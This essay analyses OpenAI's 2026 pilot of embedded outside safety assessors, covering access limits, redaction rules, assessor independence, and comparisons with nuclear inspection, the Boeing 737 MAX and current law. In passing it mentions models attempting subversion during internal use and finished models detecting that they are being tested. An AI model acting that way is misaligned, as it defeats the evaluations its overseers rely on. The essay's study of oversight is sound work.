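In its published principles for assessors, OpenAI asks them to test safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence could contradict. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or using it internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check the evidence for its safety cases and whether its teams followed the conditions in them.

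Written claims give assessors something definite to check, as in a financial audit, but a company can leave out its weakest point. METR is partly protected against this because it can set its own priorities within the training run, though OpenAI chose the run.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but the approval requirement also lets OpenAI influence who assesses it.

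### Talking to employees

Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list therefore cannot quietly report a problem to Apollo. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

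Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The confirmation rule has some justification, because an engineer may be mistaken about another team's work, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. But an auditor who learns from a clerk that some invoices are fake can use that information in the audit opinion without the managers' agreement. In DeAngelo's terms, the approved list makes assessors less likely to find a fault, and the confirmation rule makes them less likely to report one.

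### Publishing the results

Transluce and Apollo control what their reports conclude, but OpenAI sees the reports first and can request redactions. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Under OpenAI's principles, assessors also give a company time to fix a problem before they publish it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

A stricter rule stops Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, long before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a model's release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions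 to the committee. But customers, governments and other researchers will have to trust the committee to act.

OpenAI's terms also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods could be very important because the field is so small that an assessor's next employer may well be the company under assessment. The Sarbanes–Oxley cooling-off rule is law, but a breach of OpenAI's terms would be a matter between OpenAI and the assessor.

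### When a company can block a conclusion

These terms are still better than the ones METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of their review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

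METR had worked under a similar arrangement earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

Such a veto can make reports less informative even if the company never uses it. Suppose three of ten evaluations find a serious problem that is visible only in confidential records. If the company can block those findings without disclosing it, all ten public reports may show no serious problems, and readers can't tell which three to doubt. If the assessors may state that redactions affected their conclusions, readers can at least identify the three. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement.

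### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and objected to Apollo going public while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

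If Meinke is right, Apollo could properly examine at most one of its four claims, and only for one model. It could not tell whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because evidence about that comes from after training. Nightingale, an AI safety group, also judged the access insufficient for the claims. The announcement had promised only "selected" models and records for the first stage of the work, which is consistent with both readings.

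Critics had seen problems from the start. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who Von Arx said help assessors find blind spots, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had inside knowledge but also a possible grievance, since he was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired that autumn.

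OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

### Why the assessors accepted

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo took part although it had said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo wants to work inside the company mainly because it considers tests of a finished model too late. It says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's own monitoring, and a finished model may detect that it is being tested.

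Transluce expects that even limited access will give it information that outside evaluators have generally not seen. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. METR gave a similar reason for accepting the terms of the Sol evaluation, saying it wanted to try out the practical side of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

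These are good reasons to run a pilot, but they make it harder for an assessor to leave, because an organisation that resigns over poor access also gives up its chance of better access next year. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

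### The evaluators' own standards

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot.

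The forum set stricter conditions for embedded work in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared six days after Altman's pledge, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. The pilot meets some of the letter's five conditions better than others:

| Condition in the letter | The OpenAI pilot |
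|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations |
| Open methods and findings, with redactions limited in time and to specified interests | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
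| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce's funding does not come from OpenAI, but its future access does |
| The same access as senior employees who do comparable work | Access that Transluce describes as not comparable to an employee's |

Accenture's contract with Anthropic would fail the first condition, since the two companies do a great deal of other business together.

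### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluation organisations, while staff move between all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil industry evaluator with a similar background.

Donations probably influence evaluators less directly than fees do. A charity does not usually decide which company its grantee will evaluate, and the company's investors lose no grant money over an unwelcome report. Donations could also bias an evaluator either for or against a company. An evaluator whose donors own shares in Anthropic would have a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and harsh on OpenAI. Nobody has measured the influence of donations the way the Gujarat researchers measured the effect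 of their reform.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he then wrote a second essay about its gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes these objections:

- The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. It has no look-back period, so it misses people who have just left. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. One person credited on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there.
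- The same question misses job offers. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks about a job at the company, but the answer to the question was still "No".
- AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on.
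- An evaluator may soften a report in the hope that the company will invite it back, and no question on the checklist covers this.

AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts partly answers the first two objections, since a reasonable evaluator would take it to include a job offer. METR disclosed the job talks in its report on Anthropic. Under its own policy, METR also considers whether an outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. But a general duty leaves the person with the conflict to decide whether to disclose it, and a specific question is harder to overlook. The forum could easily add one about the past four years and any current job talks.

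The conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access is harder to fix, because disclosing it would not change the incentive. Every evaluator who hopes to return has this conflict, so the same disclosure would appear in every report and would not help readers decide which reports to doubt.

### Inspectors who live with the plant

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Bak-Coleman also sees nuclear inspection as the model for embedded evaluators.

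The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They have offices at the plants, but the NRC hires and pays them, and moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Plant owners fund most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, which do not depend on what inspectors find.

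Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid plant staff to tell one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector who finds a danger reports it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order the plant to shut down.

Even this arrangement can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage grew. The NRC had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001 to check the lid for cracks, but let the plant run until February 2002. Although the NRC was independent of the plant, its inspector general later concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to save the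 owner money.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. Under the system in place from 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees, and a much smaller FAA office supervised them.

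Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved parts of the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

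Those employees had all the access they needed, but they had difficulty reporting problems because the company that wanted the aircraft approved also controlled their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this role.

| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Boeing's authorised employees | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
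|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees | Boeing | Transluce and METR take no payment from OpenAI |
| Appointment | The regulator | Boeing, under FAA supervision | OpenAI picked the organisations and approves Transluce's staff |
| Access | The same as plant employees, by law | The same as other employees | What OpenAI agrees to |
| Power to stop | The regulator can shut the plant | They could refuse to approve a design, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft | None of their own, though a board committee can halt a release |

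The pilot's pay arrangements are closer to those of nuclear inspection, at least for Transluce and METR, but its appointments are closer to Boeing's because OpenAI chooses its assessors. The assessors have less access and less power to stop the company they assess than either nuclear inspectors or Boeing's employees. Their main advantage over Boeing's employees is that they work for somebody else and can tell the public when OpenAI restricts them, as Apollo did in December.

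### More access and more dependence

An outsider who tests a released model through an ordinary account sees little but is hard to punish for a harsh report. An embedded assessor may see far more, but the company can end the arrangement or refuse to renew it. Future access therefore gives even an unpaid assessor something to lose, much like the future audit fees in DeAngelo's analysis.

Suppose an outside tester finds 20 of 100 serious faults and reports them all, while an embedded assessor with deeper access finds 60. The public learns of more faults from the embedded assessor only if more than a third of its findings are published. Publishing half would reveal 30 faults, but if redactions and the assessor's fear of losing access cut the share to a quarter, the public would learn of only 15.

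Even below that level, embedding assessors could make the model safer, because the company can fix faults that the public never hears about. Goodfire's work seems designed mainly for this. But in that case the public could not use the reports to decide whether to trust the company.

Nuclear inspection shows that inspectors can have deep access without this dependence. A plant owner who dislikes an inspector's report cannot revoke the inspector's access, because the law grants it. Without such a law, a company could sign a multi-year agreement that guarantees a minimum level of access, and let someone else decide whether to renew it. Publishing every refused request, as Transluce plans to do, also makes it more embarrassing for a company to reduce access after a critical report.

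### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, but it lets companies do this themselves. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to use qualified independent outside evaluators as well. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches early and cannot find a suitable evaluator.

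The code treats evaluators as independent if they are financially and managerially independent of the company and the company does not control their conclusions. It does not ban payment. Whether Accenture would qualify is debatable, since its contract with Anthropic is large but Anthropic provides only a small part of its revenue.

The details are not yet settled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop, this one on embedded evaluations.

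California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. But the law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it does not define what would make an evaluator independent.

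SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, whether to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not list outside assessors, so an OpenAI engineer who took a concern to Apollo would have less protection under this law than one who took it to the attorney general.

As of early December 2026, no US federal law required AI companies to use independent evaluators. Two Senate bills from 2025 propose different approaches. The VET Artificial Intelligence Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments, including how independent the assessors should be. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy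 an advanced model without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. That would make AI evaluation much more like nuclear inspection. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.
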